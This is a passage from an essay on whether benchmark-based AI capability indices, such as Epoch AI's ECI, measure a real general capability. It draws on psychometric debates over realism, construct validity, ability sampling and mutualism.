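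A related argument starts from how statisticians estimate a model's parameters, which is by assuming that the model is true. Many statisticians also say that all models are false, but a realist can accept this because a false model may still be close to the truth. An anti-realist might instead take "true" to mean only "fits the observations". However, some pairs of models fit any data equally well even though one contains a single latent variable and the other contains two correlated ones. If truth is only fit, assuming either model is the same as assuming the other, so a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one.

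The argument works against people who redefine "true", but not against van Fraassen, who reads both models literally and so can tell them apart. He can use one of them in a calculation without believing it.

#### Which comes first

The remaining argument is about the direction of the equation. A reflective model for dominance treats agreement with "I would make a good military leader" as an effect of how dominant a person is. A formative model for socioeconomic status reverses the direction, because a pay rise changes a person's status but is not caused by a change in it. Borsboom and colleagues find no reason in advance to prefer either model for psychological tests. A researcher who chooses the reflective one must therefore think the trait comes before the answers.

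The equation behind the ECI treats scores as the effect of capability, so on this argument it is a realist model. But a user can treat the published value as a formative composite, which Borsboom and colleagues agree requires no trait. The user can then no longer claim that the composite causes the scores. Personality researchers have found it hard to give up such causal claims. Borsboom describes how they extracted five principal components from personality questionnaires and interpreted them as biologically based tendencies with causal powers. When a reflective five-factor model failed to fit the same kind of data, some of them blamed the method used to test it. A weighted sum of scores cannot cause those scores, and this includes the first component in Epoch AI's analysis of benchmarks.

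### Good fit without a trait

In 1978 Robert Wood showed that coin tosses can fit the Rasch model, a form of item response theory for right-or-wrong questions in which all questions have the same slope. He had people toss coins and treated the results as test answers. The tosses fit because fair coins behave as the model predicts when everyone has the same ability and every question's difficulty equals that ability. Each person then has a 50% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others.

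The coin-tossing example is less damaging than it sounds. In *Wood's coin-tossing article*, a post to a measurement discussion group, Bramley (2011) reports simulating the tosses and getting the same good fit, but his software also gave a reliability of zero. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not noise. He concludes that good fit is necessary for a meaningful scale but not sufficient. Benchmark scores would easily pass the reliability check. In Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 language models, cited in *One Capability or Many?*, scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73.

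In reply to Bramley, Paul Barrett described a case that a reliability check might not catch. He and Paul Kline once fitted the Rasch model to all 90 items of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which covers several distinct traits. As he remembers it, the procedure rejected about half the items and fitted the rest well, although they were a mixture of questions about extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism and the wish to make a good impression. Barrett concluded that such models are "blind to meaning".

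Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved a more general result in 1981. For any three pass-or-fail tests, some latent variable accounts for all the correlations between the results if and only if the results have a joint distribution. Tests taken by the same AI models always meet this condition, because an analyst can count how many models show each of the eight possible patterns of passes and failures. The latent variable can then have eight values, one for each pattern. Models with the same value have identical results, so no correlation among them remains to be explained.

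Such a variable only relabels the data, and its eight values need not be ordered from less to more capable. The existence of some latent variable is therefore not a discovery. The hypothesis that a single quantity raises every score is stronger, and data can contradict it, for example when the products of correlations described earlier are unequal.

Even when a single factor fits, the correlations don't determine whether it is a continuous quantity or a set of distinct types. David Bartholomew showed that a model with continuous factors implies the same averages, variances and correlations as a latent profile model with one more type than there are factors. A latent profile model sorts people into types and allows no differences of degree within a type. Borsboom and colleagues point out that the five factors of personality could therefore just as well be six types of person.

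Two distinct types of AI model can produce the same correlations between benchmarks as one continuous general factor. Suppose that half of all models are strong and half are weak, with none in between. On a scale where each benchmark has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, strong models average 0.9 in mathematics and 0.8 in coding, and weak models average −0.9 and −0.8. Within each type, mathematics and coding scores are unrelated. Across all models, they correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same correlation that one continuous factor with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would produce.

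A histogram would show the difference in this case, because the mathematics scores would form two clumps 1.8 units apart, each with a standard deviation of about 0.4. But factor analysis uses only the correlations, so the fit of the factor model would not reveal the clumps.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor, which is some evidence for a general capability because the language models could have produced several. But the correlations behind that factor also support every other hypothesis that predicts them equally well, including ones in which the models share no general ability. Choosing between these hypotheses requires other kinds of evidence.

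### Weaker commitments

In *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, Hood (2008) argues that Borsboom and colleagues demand too much of researchers who use reflective models. A reflective model is a hypothesis, and a researcher can propose a hypothesis without believing it. But the researcher does have to believe that evidence could in principle justify claims about unobservable things, since testing the hypothesis would otherwise be pointless. Hood calls this belief minimal epistemic realism. He defends methodological realism, the thesis that some research practices are rational only for people who hold that belief.

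Hood's main example is a 1994 study by Arthur Jensen and Li-Jen Weng, who used several methods to look for a general factor of intelligence in real and simulated data. Hood argues that formative models could also have captured the data, so Jensen and Weng's choice of reflective models makes sense only if they thought that evidence could confirm a common cause.

How much realism a researcher needs depends on the task. Hood sees no obstacle to using item response theory only to predict answers, which doesn't require believing in a trait. But if a tester concludes that Eka has more ability than Nino because Eka scored higher, the tester assumes that the ability exists and that more testing could correct the ranking. Epoch AI's index supports both prediction and ability estimates. A researcher can use it to predict an old model's score on a new benchmark without assuming a trait, but ranking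 two models by general capability requires that assumption.

Peterson (2017), in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, replies that researchers don't need even Hood's weaker belief. They need only believe that evidence can show a model to be empirically adequate, by which Peterson means consistent with the observations. Peterson's example is a twelve-item questionnaire that 1,200 people answered about their work, with four items each on autonomy, competence and relations with colleagues. Researchers who apply one common rule for assigning items to factors keep all twelve, while those who apply another, which excludes items even modestly related to a second factor, keep six. Both versions pass the usual checks. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect and 0.9 is the customary minimum, the long version scores 0.946 and the short one 0.998. Peterson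 argues that if good fit justified believing that a model is true, researchers would be justified in believing two models that contradict each other, whereas they can believe without contradiction that both are empirically adequate.

The example is too weak to support the argument. The two versions contradict each other only if the items define the factors, which is the operationalist assumption again. A realist can say that both questionnaires measure the same three needs, one with fewer questions. A continuous factor and a pair of types would be a better example, because models cannot differ only by degree and also only by kind. Even then, a realist can answer that when two rivals are equally good, we are justified in believing neither. Hood's principle is that justification is possible in principle, which a tie in one data set does not refute.

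Peterson's positive proposal does not depend on the example. Researchers can choose between models by checking them on new data, or by using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. They can also consider practical matters such as the length of a questionnaire. They can do all of this without assuming that a trait exists, and Peterson notes that realists have to use the same criteria. Adopting the ECI's reflective equation because it predicts well with few parameters would not be arbitrary. The drawback again concerns explanation. Peterson counts any empirically adequate answer to a why-question as an explanation, but a realist wants to know what produced the scores.

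### Realists who deny the trait

Realism is a standard for what counts as measurement, and realists disagree about whether anything meets it. Jensen and Weng believed the general factor of intelligence meets this standard. They thought factor analysis would be of little use in ability research unless its factors corresponded to something real. Hood is also a realist about method, but he denies that the general factor is a causal attribute of individual people.

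A realist about AI could agree with Hood that the ECI is a useful composite that nobody has shown to measure a general capability. Neither this realist nor an instrumentalist would say that Fable 5.2 owes its scores to such a capability. But the realist thinks there is a fact about whether it does, and would change position if someone found the capability. An instrumentalist would be interested in that finding only if it improved the predictions.

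### Differences between models and causes inside one

Hood's denial depends on how researchers find general factors. They compare many test-takers, usually testing each one once, and the factor summarises how the test-takers differ. Studies of AI use the same method. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a study by Burnell and colleagues that compared 29 language models, and a larger one by Ilić and Gignac, whose general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results. Such a factor describes a population of models and may not correspond to anything inside a single model.

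Borsboom and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining Albert Einstein taking an IQ test in which he has to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He perceives the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This explanation involves perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence. General intelligence is meant to explain why Einstein scores higher than other people. A standard measurement model treats his level of it as constant, so it cannot vary with his answers, as a cause would have to.

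A change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. For example, a person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody has shown that this is true of intelligence, and it does not follow from a factor model fitting a population. Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated people whose scores over time followed different structures, with one factor for some people and two or more for others. When they compared all the simulated people at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even though most of the individuals had a different structure.

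It is easy to misread percentages of variance in the same way. Genetic differences may account for 90% of the variation in people's height, but that does not make any one person's height 90% genetic. Likewise, a factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in language models' scores does not account for 75% of GPT-5's score.

Borsboom and colleagues concluded that a latent variable can cause differences between people without causing anything within a person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger disputed this in 2015, arguing that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one part of it, and ultimately in at least one individual. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, calling something a cause means saying what would happen if someone intervened to change it. If Weinberger is right, anyone who says that general intelligence causes differences in test scores must also accept that at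 least one person's scores would change if someone changed that person's intelligence.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, answers that a position on a factor is relative to a population. A value of 1 on a standard scale means only that John is above 84% of people. An intervention could lower his value to 0 by making him less intelligent or by making everyone else more intelligent. Borsboom compares this to Vincenzo Nibali's win in the 2014 Tour de France. Nibali would have finished second if he had ridden more slowly or if someone else had ridden faster. The reply requires test scores to be relative too, since John would still get the same number of questions right if everyone else became more intelligent. Borsboom calls the resulting interpretation unsatisfying and doubts that it can support research into, for example, the genes or brain structures behind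 intelligence.

The reply works less well for the ECI. Index values are partly relative, because two anchor models fix the scale. If GPT-5 had scored 2.50 on the original scale instead of 2.65, a model now at 160 would be at about 166 without being any different. But its expected benchmark scores would stay the same, because the slopes and difficulties would change with the scale. A score of 91% on WeirdML describes one model and doesn't depend on how others score. So saying that general capability caused Fable 5.2 to reach a particular score is making the kind of claim Weinberger described, about what would happen if someone changed that model.

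Comparing finished models cannot test such a claim. Retesting one finished model is not much better, because its weights no longer change and most of the variation between runs will be noise. Researchers could instead test a model repeatedly during training, while its weights are still changing, to see whether its scores rise together as comparisons between models suggest they should.

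## Positions between the two

Testing models repeatedly during training would take time and money, and people who publish benchmarks have to explain their scores before anyone has done it. They can say more than an instrumentalist would, without claiming to have found a trait, by defining an ability through its relations to other abilities or by judging each use of a score separately. A more sceptical option is to drop the question of general capability, at least for now, and ask specific questions.

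### Defining an ability by its relations

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to set out what a publisher should establish before releasing a test. Many tests had no criterion good enough to check them against. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient's anxiety, for example, may be no more accurate than the anxiety test itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the committee's answer. They call a postulated attribute such as anxiety a construct and hold that its meaning comes from the laws in which it occurs. Together these laws form a nomological network. Some of them relate constructs to one another, and at least some must involve observable things.

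Their main example is an imaginary test, X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is all a psychologist needs to use X to predict sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety also depends on other results. X correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against the rival idea that it measures academic ambition. A good theory of anxiety has to allow for the correlations researchers find without predicting ones they fail to find.

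The best argument for networks is that people use tests in situations that nobody has studied. A counsellor may have to predict how someone will behave in circumstances where nobody has correlated behaviour with the test, and a theory of anxiety gives some guidance there that a list of past correlations can't. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale that psychologists built using hospital patients with a diagnosis of psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. Professional actors also scored high, as did nurses whose supervisors thought them unafraid of mental patients. No single criterion covers all these people, but clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed each result. Success across such different cases makes it less likely that another interpretation would do equally well.

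Cronbach and Meehl also treat validity as a matter of degree. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity. Squaring the correlations suggests that at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity and about 36% is related to it, so creativity would account for between 36% and 84%. Under Borsboom's causal definition, a test is either valid or not, because the attribute either exists and affects the scores or does not.

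#### Networks for language models

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends this approach for AI. Freiesleben worries that people who read that a language model can reason will expect from it everything they expect from a person who reasons well. A nomological network makes those expectations explicit so researchers can test them.

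Freiesleben rejects the causal definition for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute, might supply an answer. But he finds that its results are mainly about narrow matters, such as addition or particular places like the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody has shown a robust link between internal structures and an ability as broad as reasoning.

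A realist could conclude that people should stop talking about measuring capabilities in language models. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. A realist could also identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but then the capability no longer causes anything. For example, a model's good results on reasoning tests do not cause its good results on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe.

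The point about interpretability shows that realists lack evidence, but they could still be right. Researchers may yet find the mechanisms. And Borsboom and colleagues require only that differences in the attribute cause differences in scores, which could be true even if no single component of a model corresponded to reasoning.

Freiesleben shows how his proposal would work for a reasoning benchmark. The designer starts with a network, which Freiesleben suggests borrowing from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, broad capabilities in the middle, including reasoning and working memory, and a general factor at the top. The designer then builds a benchmark for each task, checks that its questions represent the task and were not in the models' training data, and compares it with other benchmarks of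 the same task. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores.

The last step is to compare this score with scores for other capabilities. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. If the scores don't fit this pattern, the benchmarks or the network may be at fault, and the designer has no rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers have only recently begun to validate them rigorously. But the network comes from research on people, and some studies suggest that language models can combine very strong reasoning with very weak working memory. A designer who revises the network to fit such results also changes what "reasoning" means.

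The general capability factor makes the check on emotional intelligence hard to pass. Haznitrama and colleagues' one-factor model implies correlations of about 0.58 or more between any two of their benchmarks. If tests of emotional intelligence behave like those benchmarks, they will correlate with reasoning too. The designer would then have to decide whether the tests are contaminated or the two abilities are actually correlated in language models.

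#### Meaning without reference

Borsboom and colleagues object that a network gives a term a meaning but does not ensure that the term refers to anything. The philosopher Gottlob Frege illustrated the difference with "the morning star" and "the evening star", which have different meanings but both refer to Venus. A description can also fit several things, or nothing. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, many other attributes fit the description equally well. Borsboom and colleagues think that few psychological terms, if any, can be matched to a single attribute in this way.

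Freiesleben replies that the trouble may be that psychologists' networks are sparse. It is hard to get the same people to sit tests of many constructs, but easy to run more benchmarks on the same language model. However, more benchmarks help only if they produce different patterns of correlation. Suppose that reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge all correlate with one another at 0.7. Swapping any two of the names would leave every correlation in the network unchanged, and adding ten more capabilities that correlate with everything at 0.7 would not help. Only the content of the tasks would distinguish reasoning from coding, and the designer chose that content before collecting any data. Other kinds of evidence could do better, such as the experiments Cronbach and Meehl include, which change the test-takers. Training a model on computer code, for instance, might raise its coding scores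 much more than its science scores.

Freiesleben accepts that a good match between theory and data does not meet the causal standard. He argues that if abilities have a causal structure, it should produce systematic correlations, and that even if they have none, the match partly justifies using words like "reasoning". His position is close to instrumentalism, except that he expects researchers to write down a theory first and let the results count against it.

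Psychologists have seldom done this work themselves. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that they often use the term "construct validity" but rarely follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* calls the idea that theories are nomological networks outmoded and recommends judging theories by how well they explain. General capability has only the beginnings of a network. Ho and colleagues related it to training computation and to METR's time horizons, but nobody has set out which results it should fail to predict.

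### Evidence for each use

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that one does not validate a test, "but only a principle for making inferences". Samuel Messick made this idea central to his theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He defines validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. A test can therefore support one interpretation but not another.

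Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge whose questions are long and hard to read. Poor readers get low scores even if they know the subject, so the scores understate their knowledge. If an employer uses the same test to fill a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, the reading demand is no longer a flaw in the test. Similarly, if a model loses marks on a mathematics benchmark because it formats its answers wrongly, the score understates its mathematical ability, but a company that will feed the answers straight into other software has good reason to count the formatting errors.

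Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned the idea into a procedure. The tester first states every claim involved in a proposed interpretation and use, then evaluates those claims. The American testing profession's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* recommend this kind of approach, according to *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments*.

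Suppose a company wants Claude Fable 5.2 to repair its software overnight, with nobody checking the results, because the model has an index value of 174. The company's argument needs at least four claims:

- Testers ran and scored the benchmarks properly.
- The model would do about as well on other benchmarks of the same kinds.
- Success on benchmarks carries over to this company's code.
- The time saved is worth more than the damage from bad repairs.

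Epoch AI's credible interval is relevant to the second claim and perhaps to the first. The company needs its own evidence about its code and the cost of a failure, because the interval doesn't cover either.

Messick also counts the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but he holds that harm casts doubt on a score only when it comes from a fault in the measurement. If a developer loses customers, that is a reason to doubt the score if testers used a poor set-up for its model, but not if the model really is weaker, though the loss may still be unwelcome.

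This approach suits the mixed record of the ECI because it doesn't require deciding whether the index is valid in general. But Freiesleben complains that it leaves the construct undertheorised. Messick and Kane explain how to defend the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning, but give little help in defining reasoning. Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Freiesleben also thinks that including ethics and consequences makes it hard to tell where anyone has established validity.

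The complaint hardly affects predictions of missing scores, but it matters more for a general ranking of models, which needs a theory of capability. Applying Kane's procedure would reveal that the theory was missing but would not supply it.

Realists add that an interpretation can be valid when the test is not. If a benchmark produced random scores, the interpretation that its scores measure nothing would be strongly supported, and therefore valid. Realists also ask why we should call the interpretation "this test measures reasoning" valid rather than simply true. Messick can answer that validity describes the strength of the evidence, which, unlike truth, comes in degrees. This answer is sound, but it means that he and the realists use "validity" to mean different things.

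### Doing without a general scale

Arguments about whether AI is improving quickly, or whether a new model is a big step forward, are often about a quantity that nobody has defined. A deflationary response is to replace the general question with specific ones. People can look at the number of cyberattacks, the price of insurance against them and the results of hacking tests, instead of asking whether AI has become capable enough to threaten computer security. Each of these measures has problems, but people can at least agree on what they are disputing.

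The case for deflation is strongest when models have different strengths, since their overall ranking then depends on how much each skill counts. A decathlon has a winner because the organisers have agreed how many points a given long jump is worth. There is no such agreement on how much mathematics should count relative to software repair, and it is hard to see what observation could show that one weighting is correct.

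Complete deflation goes too far. If someone defined programming ability as the number of lines a model writes per minute, most people would see that the definition was wrong, which they could not do if the term meant whatever anyone chose. Fable 5.2 is also more capable than GPT-2 on any reasonable weighting. Specific questions raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because "software engineering" itself covers many skills. A forecaster who looked only at separate tasks would also ignore how well results on one benchmark predict results on others.

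For these reasons a deflationist may treat the proposal as provisional. People once had only a vague idea of hot and cold, which physicists eventually turned into an exact quantity, temperature.

#### How temperature became a quantity

Cronbach and Meehl used temperature as an example in 1955. People first judged heat by touch, and they valued thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what they felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why mercury expands. By then, disagreement with touch was no longer a reason to reject a thermometer.

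The philosopher Hasok Chang tells the longer story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Instrument makers needed fixed points, but even boiling water was unreliable. One eighteenth-century thermometer marks two boiling points, about eight degrees Fahrenheit apart, for water just beginning to boil and water boiling vigorously. Thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water can all be set to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about 26. To find out which was right, physicists needed to know how each liquid expands with temperature, and they could not measure that without a thermometer they already trusted.

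In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test types of thermometer without already knowing the true temperature. He compared thermometers of the same type, because two that disagree under the same conditions cannot both be right. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when they contained air at different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, although their agreement did not prove that they gave true temperatures.

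William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without relying on any particular substance. His later definition makes the ratio of two temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives out at the lower one. Thomson and James Joule then measured how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour, so physicists could correct their air thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which researchers start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and use that to correct the first.

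Analysts could apply Regnault's test to a capability index by building two versions from different halves of the benchmarks and checking whether they agree on the same models. Large disagreements would show that at least one version was wrong about general capability. AI researchers also have some advantages over psychologists, since they can reset a model, test it as often as they like and deliberately damage parts of it. A model's errors in predicting text fall quite regularly as developers use more computation, and such regularities might be a starting point for a theory.

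But the thermometer analogy fails in several ways. People mostly agreed about which of two objects felt hotter, whereas informed observers disagree sharply about how far AI has come. The common thermometer liquids gave scales of broadly similar shape, at least if water is excluded, while the ECI rose roughly linearly over a period when METR's time horizons grew exponentially. Ice melts at the same temperature whichever thermometer is used, but the ECI's two fixed points are AI models that Epoch AI chose. Designers also write new benchmarks to be difficult for current models, so the tests change as the models improve.

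Two objects left in contact stop exchanging heat when they reach the same temperature, whatever they are made of. This regularity gave physicists a reason to think that a single quantity was involved. Nobody has found a comparable regularity in the capabilities of AI models, and the correlations between benchmarks are a much weaker reason to think the same of AI capability.

### What "more capable" means on each view

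Epoch AI gives a 99% probability to the claim that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, although Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead on software engineering.

On the network view, the speaker asserts that A has more of the attribute that a stated network defines. This implies a pattern of results, for example that A should do better on most new benchmarks that depend heavily on general capability and should have a longer time horizon. B's lead in software engineering is compatible with this if the network includes narrower abilities that also affect the scores. If B won most of the new benchmarks and had the longer time horizon, the speaker would have to give up the claim about the two models, the index as a measure, or part of the network. Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data after any such revision, since otherwise a speaker could escape every refutation by revising again. Two speakers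 with different networks may also disagree about the sentence without either being wrong about the scores.

Messick and Kane would ask how the speaker intends to use the comparison. As a report of positions on the index, the comparison is well supported, and new scores that reversed the ranking would refute it. As advice to a company that wants software repaired, it already looks doubtful. A trial in which B made more acceptable repairs to the company's code would refute the advice but not the claim about the index.

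A deflationist treats the sentence as shorthand for a list of comparisons, in which A leads in mathematics and B in software engineering. Tests can refute any item on the list, but once they have settled every item, there is no further fact about which model is more capable overall. The sentence is still roughly true of Fable 5.2 and GPT-2, because no reasonable weighting reverses the order, and it would be false if GPT-2 won on nearly everything. A deflationist who takes the temperature analogy seriously has to add that a future theory could overturn today's judgements about closely matched models, just as thermometers showed that a metal railing is at the same temperature as the wooden bench beside it, even though the railing feels colder.

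## Whether a shared ability or something else makes the scores move together

Instrumentalists and realists agree that benchmark scores rise and fall together. An instrumentalist can use this pattern without knowing what causes it, as long as it lasts, but a realist needs to know the cause, because a general capability is only one of several things that could produce the pattern.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of the abilities.

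Some AI systems have had a single skill, and others have had many. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Later, developers trained language models to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and these models overtook specialised programs at many language tasks.

The difference matters even to an instrumentalist. In the contingent world, the ECI predicts well only while developers keep funding many abilities. If one stopped funding mathematics, its next model might improve at coding but not at mathematics, and a forecast from the index would then overestimate its mathematics scores, which could not happen in the deep world.

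### Spearman, Thomson and mutualism

Psychologists have faced the same choice since Spearman reported his correlations in 1904. He proposed a common cause, a "mental energy" that all mental work draws on and that people have in different amounts. Later psychologists proposed brain size, working memory or processing speed. None of these is generally accepted as the single cause.

#### Overlapping skills

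The British psychologist Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, replied that Spearman's evidence was equally compatible with there being a general ability and with there being none. He imitated test scores by throwing dice and counting some of them towards several tests. He later developed the idea into a theory in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, or "bonds". *A gaggle of g's* describes the dispute as rather one-sided, with Thomson and his supporters restating the argument in many papers and several editions of his books.

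A simple example illustrates his argument. Suppose AI models have 100 skills that vary independently and equally, so a model's level on one doesn't help predict its level on any other. Ten tests each draw on a random 50 of these skills, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on those 50. Any two tests will share about 25 skills. The correlation between their scores is the number of shared skills divided by the number in each test, so it is about 25/50, or 0.5. Some pairs will overlap more than others by chance, but nearly all the correlations will be between 0.4 and 0.6.

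The first principal component explains 55% of the variance, as it does for any ten tests that all correlate at 0.5. This is close to the half that Epoch AI found in real benchmark scores, even though no general ability is present in this case.

A model's total over all 100 skills behaves almost exactly like a general factor. It correlates with each test at 0.71, the loading a common factor would need to produce correlations of 0.5 between tests. Among models with the same total, two tests that share exactly 25 skills are uncorrelated, as the common factor model requires. But the total is a formative variable, meaning that it is defined by the skills it sums. Two models could each be good at 50 of the 100 skills without sharing any strengths.

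For benchmarks, the shared skills might include understanding a long question, doing arithmetic, keeping track of several objects and giving the answer in the required format. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests. To produce that correlation, each test would have to draw on about 73 of the 100 skills, which is plausible only if most of the skills are basic ones that nearly every test needs.

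The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to Thomson's theory of human intelligence. First, some very narrow tests depend heavily on the general factor, although they should draw on few bonds. Second, some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly, while similar ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to widely shared bonds should harm many. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) doubt that the findings behind these objections are well established. They also think some sampling is inevitable, because nobody seems able to build a test that needs only one ability.

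#### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), offered another explanation, called mutualism. They compared the mind to a lake. Across a set of lakes, clean water, plentiful plants and varied fish may go together because each supports the others, even though no single quantity makes a lake good. Similarly, better short-term memory helps a child develop better problem-solving strategies, which in turn use memory more efficiently.

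They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every ability had its own limit, drawn at random and unrelated to the other limits, and every ability slightly helped all the others to grow. Growth stops when

final level = own limit + 0.05 × (sum of the other 15 final levels)

The abilities have an average limit of 3 but settle at an average level of 12, so most of each one's final level comes from the boost the others give it. Solving the 16 equations shows that each level is proportional to the ability's own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. Because all of a person's abilities share that sum, any two of them correlate at 0.51 across people. A model with a single common factor fitted the simulated scores well. Yet people can have a high sum for different reasons, such as excellent memory, a gift for language, or the lack of any especially weak ability.

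The correlations stay positive even if a minority of abilities hinder one another. If abilities within some groups help each other more than they help the rest, the simulation produces several narrower factors below the general one. But if the help is too strong, the abilities grow without limit. With 16 abilities that all help one another equally, the multiplier for that help must be below 1/15, or about 0.067.

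Scores collected at one time can't always separate these explanations. When all the abilities help one another equally, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a common factor with equal loadings. Thomson's model may differ slightly from a factor model. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of research notes, points out that if there are fewer factors than tests, the expected scores can vary in only a few directions, while a model with more skills than tests has no such restriction. But random noise makes real scores vary in every direction, so it is unclear whether this difference can be tested.

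Data collected over time are more useful. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts both effects, and a mutualism model fit the changes better than a common-cause model did.

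The evidence is mixed. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) used data from about 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90 to test whether the general factor arises from abilities strengthening one another. The reasoning was that such a factor should be weak in small children and grow stronger with age. The factor grew only slightly stronger up to about age ten, and much or all of that increase came from older children taking more subtests. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that the reasoning behind the test is wrong.

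AI models could fit any of these accounts. Practice at reading code might help a model learn logic during training, which might in turn help it learn mathematics. If so, a model's coding score midway through training should predict how much its mathematics score improves afterwards, just as vocabulary predicted gains in reasoning.

### Budget, size and release date

Unlike people, AI models have developers, who decide how much to spend on them. Suppose that ten benchmarks test ten unrelated abilities, and that work on one ability doesn't improve the others. A model's score on each benchmark is 50 plus two effects, either of which can be negative. The first depends on the developer's budget and is the same on all ten benchmarks. The second depends on how well the work on that particular ability went. Across models, each effect has a standard deviation of 10 points.

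The variance of each score is then 10² + 10² = 200, and any two benchmarks share 100 of it, so their scores correlate at 0.5. The first component again accounts for 55% of the variance. The equation is the common factor model with the budget in place of θ, so factor analysis would find a single factor and fit the data well.

The common cause in this example is the developer's money. A realist who claims that the index measures a general capability needs the common cause to be a trait of the AI model, but this model has only ten separate abilities that received similar funding.

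Correlations between test scores describe differences between models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that scores may move together because nearly all language models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, or because they learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If every model had the same architecture and training text, neither could explain why one model does better than another on all the tests, but differences in the amount or quality of training could.

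#### Model size

Outsiders rarely know a developer's budget, but they know an open model's size, which is its number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network). Larger models cost more to train and tend to score higher. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that the largest of their three factors correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac found that size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, with diminishing returns for larger models.

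In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns makes the most direct attempt to separate model size from ability. He used 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. A standard factor analysis produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Size predicted 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is a proxy for size and that including size in the statistical model shows the factor to be illusory.

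The data support a weaker conclusion, that size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If size were the whole explanation, it would have fallen to about zero. The dominant factor may also have disappeared for another reason. The analysis that included size split it into two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, but it also replaced a linear link between ability and score with an S-shaped one. An analysis with the S-shaped link but without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared mainly because the link changed, not because size was included.

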